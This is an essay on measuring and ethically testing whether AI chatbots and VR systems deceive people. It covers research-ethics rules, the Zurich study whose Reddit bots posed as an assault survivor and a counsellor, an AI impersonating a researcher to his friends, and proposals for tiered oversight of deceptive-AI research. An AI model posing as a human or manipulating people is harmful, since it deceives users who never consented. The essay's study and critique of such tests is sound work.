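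Some prompts seem to change what a model believes. After a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, researchers found it very hard to get Gemini to admit that it wasn't. A prompt telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. The researchers concluded that the first prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about itself. If so, its claim to be Qwen was false but sincere, though a user who trusted the claim would be just as wrong as if Gemini had lied.

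Newer evidence suggests that the beliefs of capable models are fairly consistent, at least when nothing gives them a reason to mislead. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They asked 16 questions about each case, some about how likely something was and others that called for a decision or offered a bet. They then used some of a model's answers about each case to infer a single number representing its belief, and tried to predict its other answers from that number.

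For highly capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions for weaker models were much worse. This is good evidence that a strong model's statements and decisions are related. However, a model that consistently pretended that healthy patients were ill would also fit a single number, which would represent the pretence. Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's belief can change considerably while it reasons, so its belief in one conversation may be a poor guide to its belief in another.

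Asking the model directly isn't conclusive either. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no feedback-based training that depends only on a model's behaviour is certain to make it honest, even if all the feedback is correct. In the paper's example, a model answers questions about the weather, and its developers know the temperature, rainfall and wind speed but not whether the sun was shining. An honest model and one that gives whatever answers the developers would judge true will agree about the rain but may disagree about the sunshine, where the developers can't correct them.

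The theorem concerns training, not tests, and an idealised model that performs optimally however its environment changes. It does not rule out that some method usually produces honesty, or that researchers could tell the two models apart by examining their internal workings. But testers who can check only some of a model's answers face the same ambiguity about the rest.

### What the theoretical limits assume

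Several authors have tried to prove that certain tests or certain deceptions must fail. Their results depend on assumptions that experiments with people rarely meet.

In *Variations of the Turing Test in the Age of Internet and Virtual Reality*, Neumann, Reichenberger and Ziegler (2009) proved that a variant of the Turing test is undecidable, meaning that no fixed procedure can always reach the right verdict. The interrogator must distinguish a human from a finite-state machine, the kind of simple device that might control a lift. Suppose the interrogator declares after some conversation that the other party is not such a machine. Someone could then build a finite-state machine that stores that entire conversation. The interrogator would ask this machine the same questions, receive the same answers and reach the same verdict, which would now be wrong. The opposite verdict can also be wrong,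 because a more powerful computer can imitate any finite-state machine exactly.

The proof assumes that the interrogator always asks the same questions after the same answers, and must reach a verdict with certainty after a finite number of exchanges. It also puts no limit on the machine's size, and the problem becomes decidable if the machine's number of states has a known limit. In practice, a machine that doesn't know what the interrogator will ask needs a reply for every possible conversation. If the interrogator chose from only 1,000 messages at each of eight turns, there would be 10²⁴ possible sequences of questions. More importantly, the theorem doesn't prevent experimenters from measuring deception, because they already know which party is the machine and only need to count how often interrogators get it wrong.

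The physicist David Deutsch's argument in *The Fabric of Reality* (1997) is more relevant to headsets. Deutsch defines a virtual environment as accurate only if it responds as intended to *every* action the user might take. He imagines a simulation of Wimbledon's Centre Court in which a player can make just two perceptibly different moves each second. After about four minutes, there are more possible games than atoms in the universe. A visitor who finds one discrepancy knows that the simulation is inaccurate, but no amount of exploring can certify that it is accurate, because an action the visitor didn't try might have produced an unintended response.

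Deutsch adds that such tests can't even show that a simulation is *probably* accurate. A virtual roulette wheel that looks fair for thousands of spins may still follow a secret pattern, though ten zeros in a row would be good evidence that something is wrong with it.

This rules out proving by experiment that no user could ever tell a simulation from the real place. But a simulation can deceive someone without being accurate in Deutsch's sense, because it only has to respond properly to what that person actually does. The recorded room in the 2012 headset experiment, for instance, deceived participants who avoided looking down. Researchers can also use a sample to estimate how often a certain kind of user will discover a flaw within, say, ten minutes, since this depends on what these users tend to do, not on everything they could do. The estimate will go out of date if their habits change,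 as when a popular video teaches them what to look for.

Sisini, Sisini and Sisini (2023), in *Theoretical limits of Virtual Reality*, argue that a simulation can deceive someone who only watches it, but not someone who can interfere with it. In their example, a builder shows an observer a point of light moving in a circle and says that it represents a charge held in orbit by an attractive force. The light is actually attached to a spinning disc that the observer can't see. The disc has only one *degree of freedom* (an independent quantity needed to describe a system's state), which is its angle. The charge would have two, because it could also move towards or away from the centre. If the observer only measures the light's position over time, the results are consistent with the builder's claim. But an observer who can stop the light with a rod can discover the deception, because a real charge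 would then fall towards the centre and the light doesn't. Other simulations hide some of their degrees of freedom, and an observer who acts on the visible ones may discover that hidden ones affect them.

*Virtualization of Classical Reality* (Sisini, 2023) presents a theorem that a simpler system can reproduce every position a passive observer measures in the original. The theorem applies when the original has a finite number of coordinates, at least one of which changes continuously in a single direction, and is watched for a finite time. For example, a tellurion, a clockwork model of the Sun, Earth and Moon, reproduces their positions to scale. Its gears have one degree of freedom, whereas Sisini describes the real motions of the Earth and Moon with six coordinates.

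The claim that interaction defeats deception is much less secure. The spinning disc fails because its builder copied only one path, not how a charge responds to being stopped. Software could easily calculate that response. Sisini and colleagues concede that no interference would expose an exact copy, and that observers are sure to classify a system correctly only if they can act on all of its degrees of freedom. Their observer also measures carefully and knows the laws of physics. The people in the 2012 experiment could turn their heads, yet they didn't notice the missing motion parallax.

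The argument has one practical use, which is in designing tests. The recorded experimenter, like the light on the disc, followed a fixed course whatever anybody said to him. A test that lets people only watch may greatly overstate how well such a system would deceive people who can ask unexpected questions or touch something. If people can do these things in ordinary use, they should be able to do them in the test.

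### A specification for a defensible test

A test result is hard to interpret, and easy to exaggerate, unless the tester specifies six things in advance. The example in the table is an invented company that wants to show that users seldom mistake its companion chatbot for a person.

| | What to specify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The system, its version and instructions, and the false belief | Version 3, with its normal instructions, leaves fewer than 1% of new users believing that a person writes its messages |
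| Population | Who takes part and how the tester chooses them | A random sample of adults who have just signed up, with a separate sample of people with cognitive impairments |
| Knowledge | What participants learn beforehand | The app's usual notice that the chatbot is software, and nothing about what the test measures |
| Duration | How long they use the system, and when the tester asks about their beliefs | Two weeks of ordinary use, with questions at the end |
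| Comparison | The group or condition that gives the result its meaning | Users who answer the same questions straight after an explanation that the messages come from software |
| Threshold | The result that would support the claim | An upper 95% limit below 1% |

The claim in the example covers only how the chatbot behaves under its normal instructions. To claim that nobody could easily make the chatbot pass for a person, the company would have to let skilled testers rewrite those instructions and report the best result they achieved.

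The comparison group shows how many people give the wrong answer through carelessness. If 2% of those who have just read the explanation still answer "a person", the chatbot could fail the test without deceiving anybody. The company could reduce this problem by asking everyone to explain their answer.

The threshold, like an equivalence margin, is convincing only if the company chooses it before seeing the data. It also determines how many people the test needs. With 299 participants, the chatbot would pass only if none of them believed it was a person. A chatbot that deceives 1 user in 500, well below the 1% threshold, would still fail this test 45% of the time. With 780 participants, the company could allow up to three false beliefs and still keep the upper limit below 1%, and the same chatbot would pass 93% of the time. Fourteen or more false beliefs would be good evidence that the true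 rate is above 1%. Between four and thirteen, the test would be inconclusive, and the company could not make its claim.

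## What may testers do to the people they deceive?

A company that wants to know whether its chatbot passes for a person can't tell participants what it is testing without changing the result. When researchers warned viewers that at least one of five clips was a deepfake, many began to suspect genuine clips too. But if the company conceals its purpose, participants agree to something other than what happens to them. Some might have refused if they had known the truth, and Athabasca University's *Principle E* describes this possibility as the serious ethical dilemma of such research.

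Many discrimination tests avoid this problem, because the people judging the clips know everything about the experiment except which clips are real. The problem arises with naive participants, and is more serious the more a false belief could upset them or lead them to do something they regret.

### Milgram and Baumrind

The best-known dispute about deceiving participants concerns Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments at Yale in the 1960s. *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments* (Slater, Antley and colleagues, 2006) recounts that his volunteers thought they were helping to study how punishment affects learning. Each had to give another man increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers in a memory test. The man was Milgram's accomplice, and the shocks were fake. In one version, 65% of 40 volunteers continued to the maximum of 450 volts despite his screams.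 Almost all the volunteers showed signs of distress.

The psychologist Diana Baumrind objected in *Some Thoughts on Ethics of Research* (1964) that people come to a laboratory ready to trust the researcher, and that Milgram had used this trust to distress and humiliate them. She thought the experience could damage their view of themselves and their ability to trust authorities in future, and that a friendly conversation afterwards might not repair this.

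Milgram replied the same year that he had not expected such extreme tension. When he surveyed the volunteers later, 84% were glad to have taken part and about 1% were sorry. A psychiatrist who interviewed 40 of them a year after the experiment found no sign of lasting harm.

The survey is reasonable evidence that few volunteers resented what Milgram had done, but weaker evidence that he had not harmed them, because people who believed they were giving dangerous shocks had a strong motive to think it was for something worthwhile. Being glad afterwards also cannot replace consent. The defence that the distress was unexpected applies only to the first sessions, and Milgram ran many more after those. Gina Perry, who studied the records of the experiments, later found that many volunteers had gone home without learning that the shocks were fake.

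Baumrind later extended the criticism to deceptive research in general. According to a summary from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, the objections include that deception prevents truly informed consent, fails to respect people's dignity, makes them less honest with later researchers and damages the field's reputation. Researchers can investigate whether deception has the last two effects, but the first two are objections on principle, which they cannot fully answer by being careful.

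### What the rules allow

The American Psychological Association's ethics code permits deception under conditions. The version in force since 2017 sets three main ones:

- the study's likely value must justify the deception, and no workable alternative without deception may exist;
- researchers must not deceive people about a study that they could reasonably expect to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress;
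- they must explain the deception as early as they can, at the latest when they finish collecting data, and let participants withdraw their data.

The association has been revising the code, and APA's *Ethics Committee Presents* listed a discussion of the current draft for August 2026.

The right to withdraw data can bias a test. Suppose a chatbot deceives 300 of 1,000 participants, and 60 of those 300 are so embarrassed at the debriefing that they withdraw their answers. The remaining data would show 240 deceptions among 940 people, or 25.5%, when the true rate was 30%. The testers can respect the withdrawals and still report that the rate among all 1,000 lies between 24%, if none of the 60 were deceived, and 30%, if all of them were.

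The US Common Rule, which governs research that federal agencies conduct or support, can exempt some deceptive research from its usual requirements. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) limits this exemption to "benign behavioral interventions" on consenting adults. The intervention must be brief, harmless, painless and unlikely to have a significant lasting effect, and the researchers must have no reason to think participants will find it offensive or embarrassing. Participants must first be told that they will be "unaware of or misled regarding the nature or purposes of the research", and agree to take part anyway.

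Guidance from an advisory committee, published by HHS (2017), includes two examples in which participants know that the researchers are withholding some information. In one, restaurant customers agree to fill in a survey after their meal, unaware that the researchers are varying whether a suggested tip appears. The committee considered this exempt. In the other, students try a simulated dating app, and a supposed match who belongs to the research team rejects them. The committee did not consider this exempt, because many students would feel shame or humiliation, perhaps including at the debriefing. A test of whether people fall for a flirtatious chatbot such as Big sis Billie would resemble the dating app study much more than the restaurant study.

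The committee takes "brief" to mean a few minutes to a few hours on a single day. The previous section's example, a two-week test of a companion chatbot, would therefore not qualify, even if nobody minded being deceived.

Research that isn't exempt needs the approval of an ethics board, which can waive or alter the requirement for informed consent. For a waiver, the study must involve no more than minimal risk, according to CHOP, a children's hospital in Philadelphia. The Code of Federal Regulations' *45 CFR Subtitle A* (2020) also requires that the research could not practicably be done without the waiver, that the waiver will not harm participants' rights and welfare, and that participants will be told more afterwards whenever appropriate.

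Local rules can be more specific. Under the University of Maine's *Deception & Incomplete Disclosure in Human Subjects Research Guidance*, the board may refuse a study with more than minimal risk if it hides something participants would consider material to their decision to take part. Researchers can investigate what is material by describing the whole study, including the deception, to a separate group of similar people and asking whether they would have agreed to it. Even if all 100 people in such a group say yes, up to about 3% of the real participants might have refused, by the rule of three.

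### The Zurich experiment

For several months, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-generated comments on r/changemyview without asking anyone for permission. People use this Reddit forum to explain an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Moderators revealed the experiment to the forum's 3.8 million users in April 2025, as Ho (2025) reported in *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum*.

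The researchers used 13 accounts to post more than a thousand comments, according to heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit*. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* describes how the accounts posed as people with relevant experience, such as a survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The software also used individuals' posting histories to tailor its arguments to them, according to BGR's *Researchers Ran An Unauthorized AI Experiment On Redditors*.

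The people who read and answered these comments had not agreed to this, and neither had the moderators. The forum's rules banned automated accounts and undisclosed AI. The researchers contacted the moderators only after the study ended.

University researchers who secretly tested AI-generated comments on Reddit users replied to criticism that the project had ethics approval and was meant to explore the threat from persuasive AI. "We believe the benefits outweigh the risks," they said in a statement quoted in The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. The forum's moderators called the experiment psychological manipulation. According to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025), the moderators also pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with data from the same forum without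 experimenting on people who hadn't consented.

The university at first stood by its approval of the study, although the principal investigator received a warning, as Retraction Watch reported in *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The university then announced an investigation that would cover its own review procedures, and said the researchers had decided not to publish their results. Reddit banned the accounts. Its chief lawyer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical", and the company was considering legal action, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

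The researchers had a scientific reason for secrecy. People who know they are in a study may read arguments more critically, or change their minds to be helpful. A forum where people come to have their views challenged is also an unusually good place to observe persuasion. A study that only generates responses to old forum posts can't show whether the people who wrote the posts would have been convinced.

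However, keeping the study secret did not require the software to pose as an assault survivor. A reader who had survived an assault might describe it in reply, believing the other person had survived one too. Another might follow advice from software posing as a counsellor. The researchers couldn't know who would read a comment, so they couldn't screen out minors or people in distress. The false identities also made the results harder to interpret, because readers may have changed their minds out of respect for the claimed experience rather than because the argument was good.

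The defence that benefits outweigh risks is also weak because the people who took the risks had no say in weighing them. The Common Rule did not govern this Swiss study, but its conditions for a waiver suggest what was missing. It is hard to argue that the secrecy left people's rights unharmed when they had joined a forum whose rules excluded bots. The researchers could have asked the moderators to announce that some comments over the next six months might be written by AI for a study, and to let users opt out. Some people would have become more suspicious, but the announcement needn't have identified any account.

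*A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, a statement by Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias for the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, also calls the experiment unethical. Judging by the title, they don't object to public-interest experiments as such. Withholding the results keeps researchers from benefiting from such a study, but it also means that deceiving the users did even less good.

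### Protections in the Personal Imitation Game

Wellyanto and colleagues also had an AI impersonate the lead author in chats with 20 of his friends, without telling them that an AI was involved. The friends had at least agreed to take part in a study. In the earlier version without AI, everyone knew that one player would be lying, and the university's ethics board classed the study as exempt. For the version with AI, the researchers obtained approval under a separate protocol that specifically allowed them to conceal the AI until the debriefing.

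A facilitator watched every chat and could halt it if participants began to discuss identifying information or if the AI revealed something about a third party. Neither happened. Participants received $10 for each round that involved the AI, whatever they guessed, so the deception cost nobody any prize money. At the end of the session, the researchers asked participants whether any player might have been an AI before explaining the deception from a script. The order matters because people who know about a trick tend to remember clues they ignored at the time.

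| | Zurich experiment | Personal Imitation Game | DeepMind's manipulation trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did people know they were in a study? | No | Yes | Yes |
| What they could falsely believe | That a person had written the comments | That every player was human | That invented charities and products existed |
| Prior review | University approval | A protocol that specifically authorised hiding the AI | An internal board chaired by independent academics |
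| How they learned the truth | From the forum's moderators, after the study | From a scripted debriefing at the end of the session | From a video, a text and a compulsory quiz at the end |

The protocol was much better than Zurich's, but the participants were friends of the man who was deceiving them, and may have found it harder to refuse or complain than strangers would. On the other hand, they could raise the deception with him later, which a stranger on Reddit could not.

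The people with the strongest grievance may be those who never took part, and an ethics review that considers only the participants would overlook them. The AI drew on one author's conversations with 2,949 people, none of whom had explicitly consented. Some had died and could not have been asked. The author removed names and sensitive conversations, kept the raw messages on his own device and destroyed the processed ones after the study. Wellyanto and colleagues still acknowledge that sending someone a private message doesn't give permission for other uses of it.

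### Does debriefing undo the deception?

According to Athabasca University's *Principle H*, a debriefing should help participants understand the study and remove any harmful effects of the deception. Testers can tell participants what was false, but participants may still believe or remember it afterwards.

*Perseverance in Self-Perception and Social Perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) describes an experiment in which students tried to tell genuine suicide notes from invented ones and received false scores. The researchers then explained that the scores had nothing to do with how well the students had done. Students given high scores still rated their own ability higher than students given low scores did. A fuller explanation that also described how such impressions tend to persist removed most of the difference.

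People can keep a false memory after they stop believing it. Clark, Nash and colleagues (2012), in *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events*, filmed people copying simple actions and later showed them doctored videos in which they appeared to perform additional ones. Many came to remember the additional actions. When the researchers told them which actions were fake, their belief weakened considerably, but some still had something like a memory of performing them. Similarly, someone who sees an AI-altered photograph of a bride smiling could still remember the smile after learning that it was added.

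Larger studies of misinformation are more encouraging. For *Debriefing Works*, Greene and colleagues (2023) contacted 1,547 people a week after showing them fake news stories about COVID-19 and debriefing them in detail. People now believed the stories less and had fewer false memories of them, and the stories' small effects on their health plans were gone.

In a meta-analysis of 32 studies with 6,527 participants, Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) found that misinformation still had a small average effect after it was corrected, equivalent to a correlation of 0.05 and only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). The small average is reassuring, but a few people could still be thoroughly misled.

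A debriefing also differs from other corrections because the person giving it has just admitted to lying. Most participants probably take the admission as a reason to believe the explanation. But people fooled in the 2012 headset experiment were often unsure afterwards whether the live view was really live. In such experiments, testers should therefore remove participants' headsets before debriefing them.

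Testers can check whether a debriefing worked by measuring the false belief again. Akbulut and colleagues used a quiz, which was a good way to check that participants had read and understood the debriefing. But the quiz could not show whether they would still prefer one side of a policy debate because of arguments they had forgotten. Finding that out would require another questionnaire some weeks later.

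The control group needs a debriefing too, because a questionnaire can itself create false beliefs and memories, as may have happened in the robbery experiment.

### Vulnerable people and lasting distrust

Researchers often have the most reason to exclude the people whom software could harm most. HHS guidance limits the exemption for harmless experiments to adults who can themselves agree to take part, so a study doesn't qualify if a participant needs a legal representative to decide. A test of whether people with dementia mistake a chatbot for a human friend would therefore need a full review.

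Excluding such people protects them from harm during the test, but the product can still harm them later. The family of a man like Thongbue Wongbandue could reasonably ask why nobody had checked how the chatbot would affect him.

Testers could study a correction instead of a deception. Suppose people with mild cognitive impairment are already using a companion chatbot. Researchers could obtain their consent, with relatives involved if they wish, and randomly give half of them clearer and more frequent reminders that it is software. If fewer people in this half later believe that a person writes the messages, the difference shows how many people the ordinary version was leaving with that mistaken belief. Nobody is worse informed than before the study. But the researchers would have to correct the remaining errors promptly, and the method can't show what the chatbot could make people believe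 if someone set it up to mislead them.

Jason Collins explains in *The AI that wasn't* (2025) that experimental economists have a strong norm against telling participants anything untrue, partly because people who discover a deception may be less trusting in later studies. Economists do accept leaving things out, since few experiments could work if everyone knew all the conditions. Psychologists and human-computer interaction researchers have no such norm against telling participants untrue things.

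Collins gives examples of experiments in which the "AI" didn't exist. In one, the researchers themselves wrote the advice about replacing ingredients in meals, so that exactly 75% of it would be right. In another, they told people that a system was 85% accurate when its accuracy on the test cases was 66.5%. Each lie has an understandable purpose, but many online participants take part in one study after another and may learn not to believe what researchers say about AI.

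That would eventually make deception tests less accurate. Suppose a chatbot deceives 40% of unsuspecting people and 10% of suspicious ones. If half the regular participants have become suspicious, the measured rate will be 25%, and the chatbot will seem safer than it is for the general public.

Debriefing can have a similar effect outside the laboratory. In Greene and colleagues' study, people also became less likely to accept new fake stories. This helps only if they still believe true ones, and in another experiment, labelled AI videos made people doubt authentic footage.

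### Virtual reality and "perceptual integrity"

*Real Virtuality* (2016), by the philosophers Michael Madary and Thomas Metzinger, proposed a code of conduct for virtual reality. Under the code, researchers should not run an experiment if they can foresee that it will cause serious or lasting harm. They should also tell participants that immersive virtual reality can have lasting effects on behaviour, and that some of its risks may still be unknown.

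The warning is useful in deception tests because it lets researchers inform people about a real risk without revealing the trick. It doesn't settle whether researchers may replace the wearer's view of a room with a recording. Lasting harm seems unlikely if the participant stays seated and the recording lasts a few minutes. It would be much more likely if the participant walked about, since a person who trusts a false view of the floor can fall.

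O'Hagan, Gugenheimer and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting People, Places & Media*, go further and argue that everyday augmented reality will require new human rights. They expect people to wear headsets or glasses all day, which would let companies and governments change what wearers see. Four interests need protection, in their view:

- *perceptual autonomy*, which concerns who may alter a person's perception;
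- *perceptual agency*, which concerns what they may alter;
- *cognitive autonomy*, which concerns attempts to manipulate what people think and do;
- *perceptual integrity*, which concerns the spread of false or misleading information through what people perceive.

These are proposals, not existing legal rights. But the idea of perceptual integrity helps describe what was distinctive about the experiment in which a headset disguised a bin as a flower pot. The participants had consented to let software alter their view, but that consent didn't extend to a particular falsehood about what was on the floor.

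O'Hagan and colleagues also discuss "consent to augment" for people whose appearance a headset changes. Testers in a laboratory needn't worry about this, but in a street a headset could make a passer-by look threatening or undressed when only the wearer has signed a consent form.

### Testing without concealment

Researchers can reduce or avoid deception in several ways, but each changes what the test measures.

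Participants who agree beforehand to unspecified deception give more genuine consent, but the warning will probably make them harder to fool. If a system deceives them anyway, that is stronger evidence that it can deceive people. But a failure is weaker evidence that the system is safe, since ordinary users get no such warning. This kind of consent would therefore give an unfair advantage to a company that wants to show its chatbot rarely deceives anyone. Testers could estimate the advantage by telling some participants only that the study withholds information and explicitly warning others that it may mislead them.

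Restricting the test to harmless false beliefs also limits what it can show. Akbulut and colleagues consider it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment, so they invented the charities, funds and supplements. To prevent participants from discovering this, they forbade them to leave the browser window and look the charities up. Participants could lose no more than a small bonus. The researchers treat these small effects as a possible indicator of larger ones. But someone who gives up part of a bonus after talking to a chatbot wouldn't necessarily hand over their savings, and in ordinary life they could have checked whether the charity existed.

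Simulated users can't be wronged by deception, but they also hold no human beliefs for the system to change. Akbulut and colleagues point out that manipulation succeeds only if a person changes their view.

The most ambitious alternative is to tell people that a situation is virtual and see whether they react anyway. Slater and colleagues restaged Milgram's experiment with a virtual woman projected on screens around the participant. She asked for the experiment to stop as the shocks increased, and eventually slumped forward. Of the 34 participants, 23 saw and heard her. The other 11 met her for a few seconds, then received only her written answers, which included no protests.

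All 11 people in the text group gave all 20 shocks, though one had wanted to stop. In the group who could see her, 6 of 23 stopped early and 12 had wanted to. When she stared silently after a question near the end, these participants waited a median of 23 seconds before declaring the answer wrong, and eight read the question out again. The median wait in the text group was 7 seconds. Nobody believed she was real, but some had to keep reminding themselves that nothing was happening.

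The numbers probably understate the reaction a little, because the researchers excluded someone who had stopped after only five shocks. The researchers describe the study as free of deception, which isn't quite right, because they told participants that the study was testing whether discomfort would help the virtual woman remember, when her answers followed a script. But this was a far milder deception than Milgram's, and participants knew all along that they weren't hurting anyone.

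For research on obedience, using a virtual victim seems a reasonable compromise. Participants no longer believe that someone is in pain, but they still feel much of the conflict between sympathy and instructions. The experiment cannot test deception, because participants have no false belief about the victim to measure. It tests presence instead. Slater and colleagues recognise that the solution is also temporary. If people could no longer readily distinguish a virtual victim from a real one, the experiment would raise the same ethical problem as Milgram's.

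### Building a deceptive system in order to test it

To test a system's capacity to deceive, testers often have to make it more deceptive than it would otherwise be. This can warn people about what others could do with such a system, but it also risks doing the work of building it for them.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* proposes assigning research projects to levels modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories. Assessors would rate a project by what someone could do with the result, not by what the researchers intend. They would consider how many ethical principles misuse would violate, how severe and reversible the harm would be, how many people it could affect, and whether it would fall mainly on vulnerable people. The highest score on any of these would determine the project's level.

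| Level | Research it covers | Safeguards it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minimal risk, such as a trick in a game's tutorial that is immediately revealed | Ordinary research practice and documentation |
| 2 | Extended deception in a bounded or consensual setting | Isolated code, controlled access and publication guidelines |
| 3 | Deception that could cause significant or lasting harm | Institutional oversight, monitoring, and a method of detecting or countering the deception |
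| 4 | Systems designed to evade detection or cause irreversible harm | Notice to regulators, outside security audits and limits on publication |

The most useful part of the scheme is the requirement at level 3 to also develop a defence. The Personal Imitation Game could be classed as level 2 because it took place in a consensual setting, or as level 3 because a criminal could use the same kind of program to defraud someone's relatives. Level 3 would have required the researchers to develop a way to detect such an impostor, not just describe the excessive emojis that gave theirs away.

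The scheme gives less weight to whether researchers wronged the participants. A crude chatbot that could do little damage if other people used it might receive a low rating, even if the researchers planned to use it on bereaved people without their knowledge. Ethics boards would still have to ask about consent separately.

The paper's main argument for allowing such research is that deceptive abilities appear in capable models anyway, so a ban would mostly prevent people from learning to detect them. This is a good argument for studying existing models but a weaker one for making a model more deceptive, which needs a separate reason. One reason might be that a criminal could do the same with a few hours' work, as with the persona that doubled GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test.

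The paper also argues that researchers can't develop detectors without building a deceptive system, just as they can't develop a treatment for a virus without studying it. That claim is too strong, because researchers greatly improved a video detector by training it on clips from a publicly available generator they hadn't built. The comparison with viruses also fails when the work is published. A laboratory can describe a pathogen in a journal without releasing it, but if a deceptive system consists mainly of a prompt, describing it in full releases it.

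Wellyanto and colleagues published their prompt and destroyed the message archive, so other researchers can read the instructions but can't rerun the same impersonator. If a prompt would be more dangerous, testers could publish the success rate and give the wording only to the developer and researchers who need to check the result.

### The EU AI Act

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, prohibits marketing or using an AI system with purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques only if it meets two conditions. The system must materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and this must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A separate clause covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. A laboratory test in which someone briefly mistakes a recording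 for a live view would fall well short of significant harm.

The Act also exempts research, testing and development done before a system reaches the market. According to *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, the European Commission confirms in its guidelines that systems developed solely to research deceptive stimuli fall outside the Act's scope. A company can't rely on this exemption for a product it already sells. Other laws, such as those on data protection, still apply to research.

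The exemption for work before marketing doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. For systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that help to select job applicants, Articles 60 and 61 generally require informed consent before such a test. Testers must tell participants the nature and objectives of the test, so they can hardly conceal that it is about deception. Participants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason.

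Most companion chatbots and video generators aren't in the high-risk category, so these consent rules wouldn't govern a typical deception test. They would also be hard to apply to one, because the Act requires that testers be able to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. A tester can't reverse a false memory as dependably as an employer can reconsider an applicant whom the software rejected.
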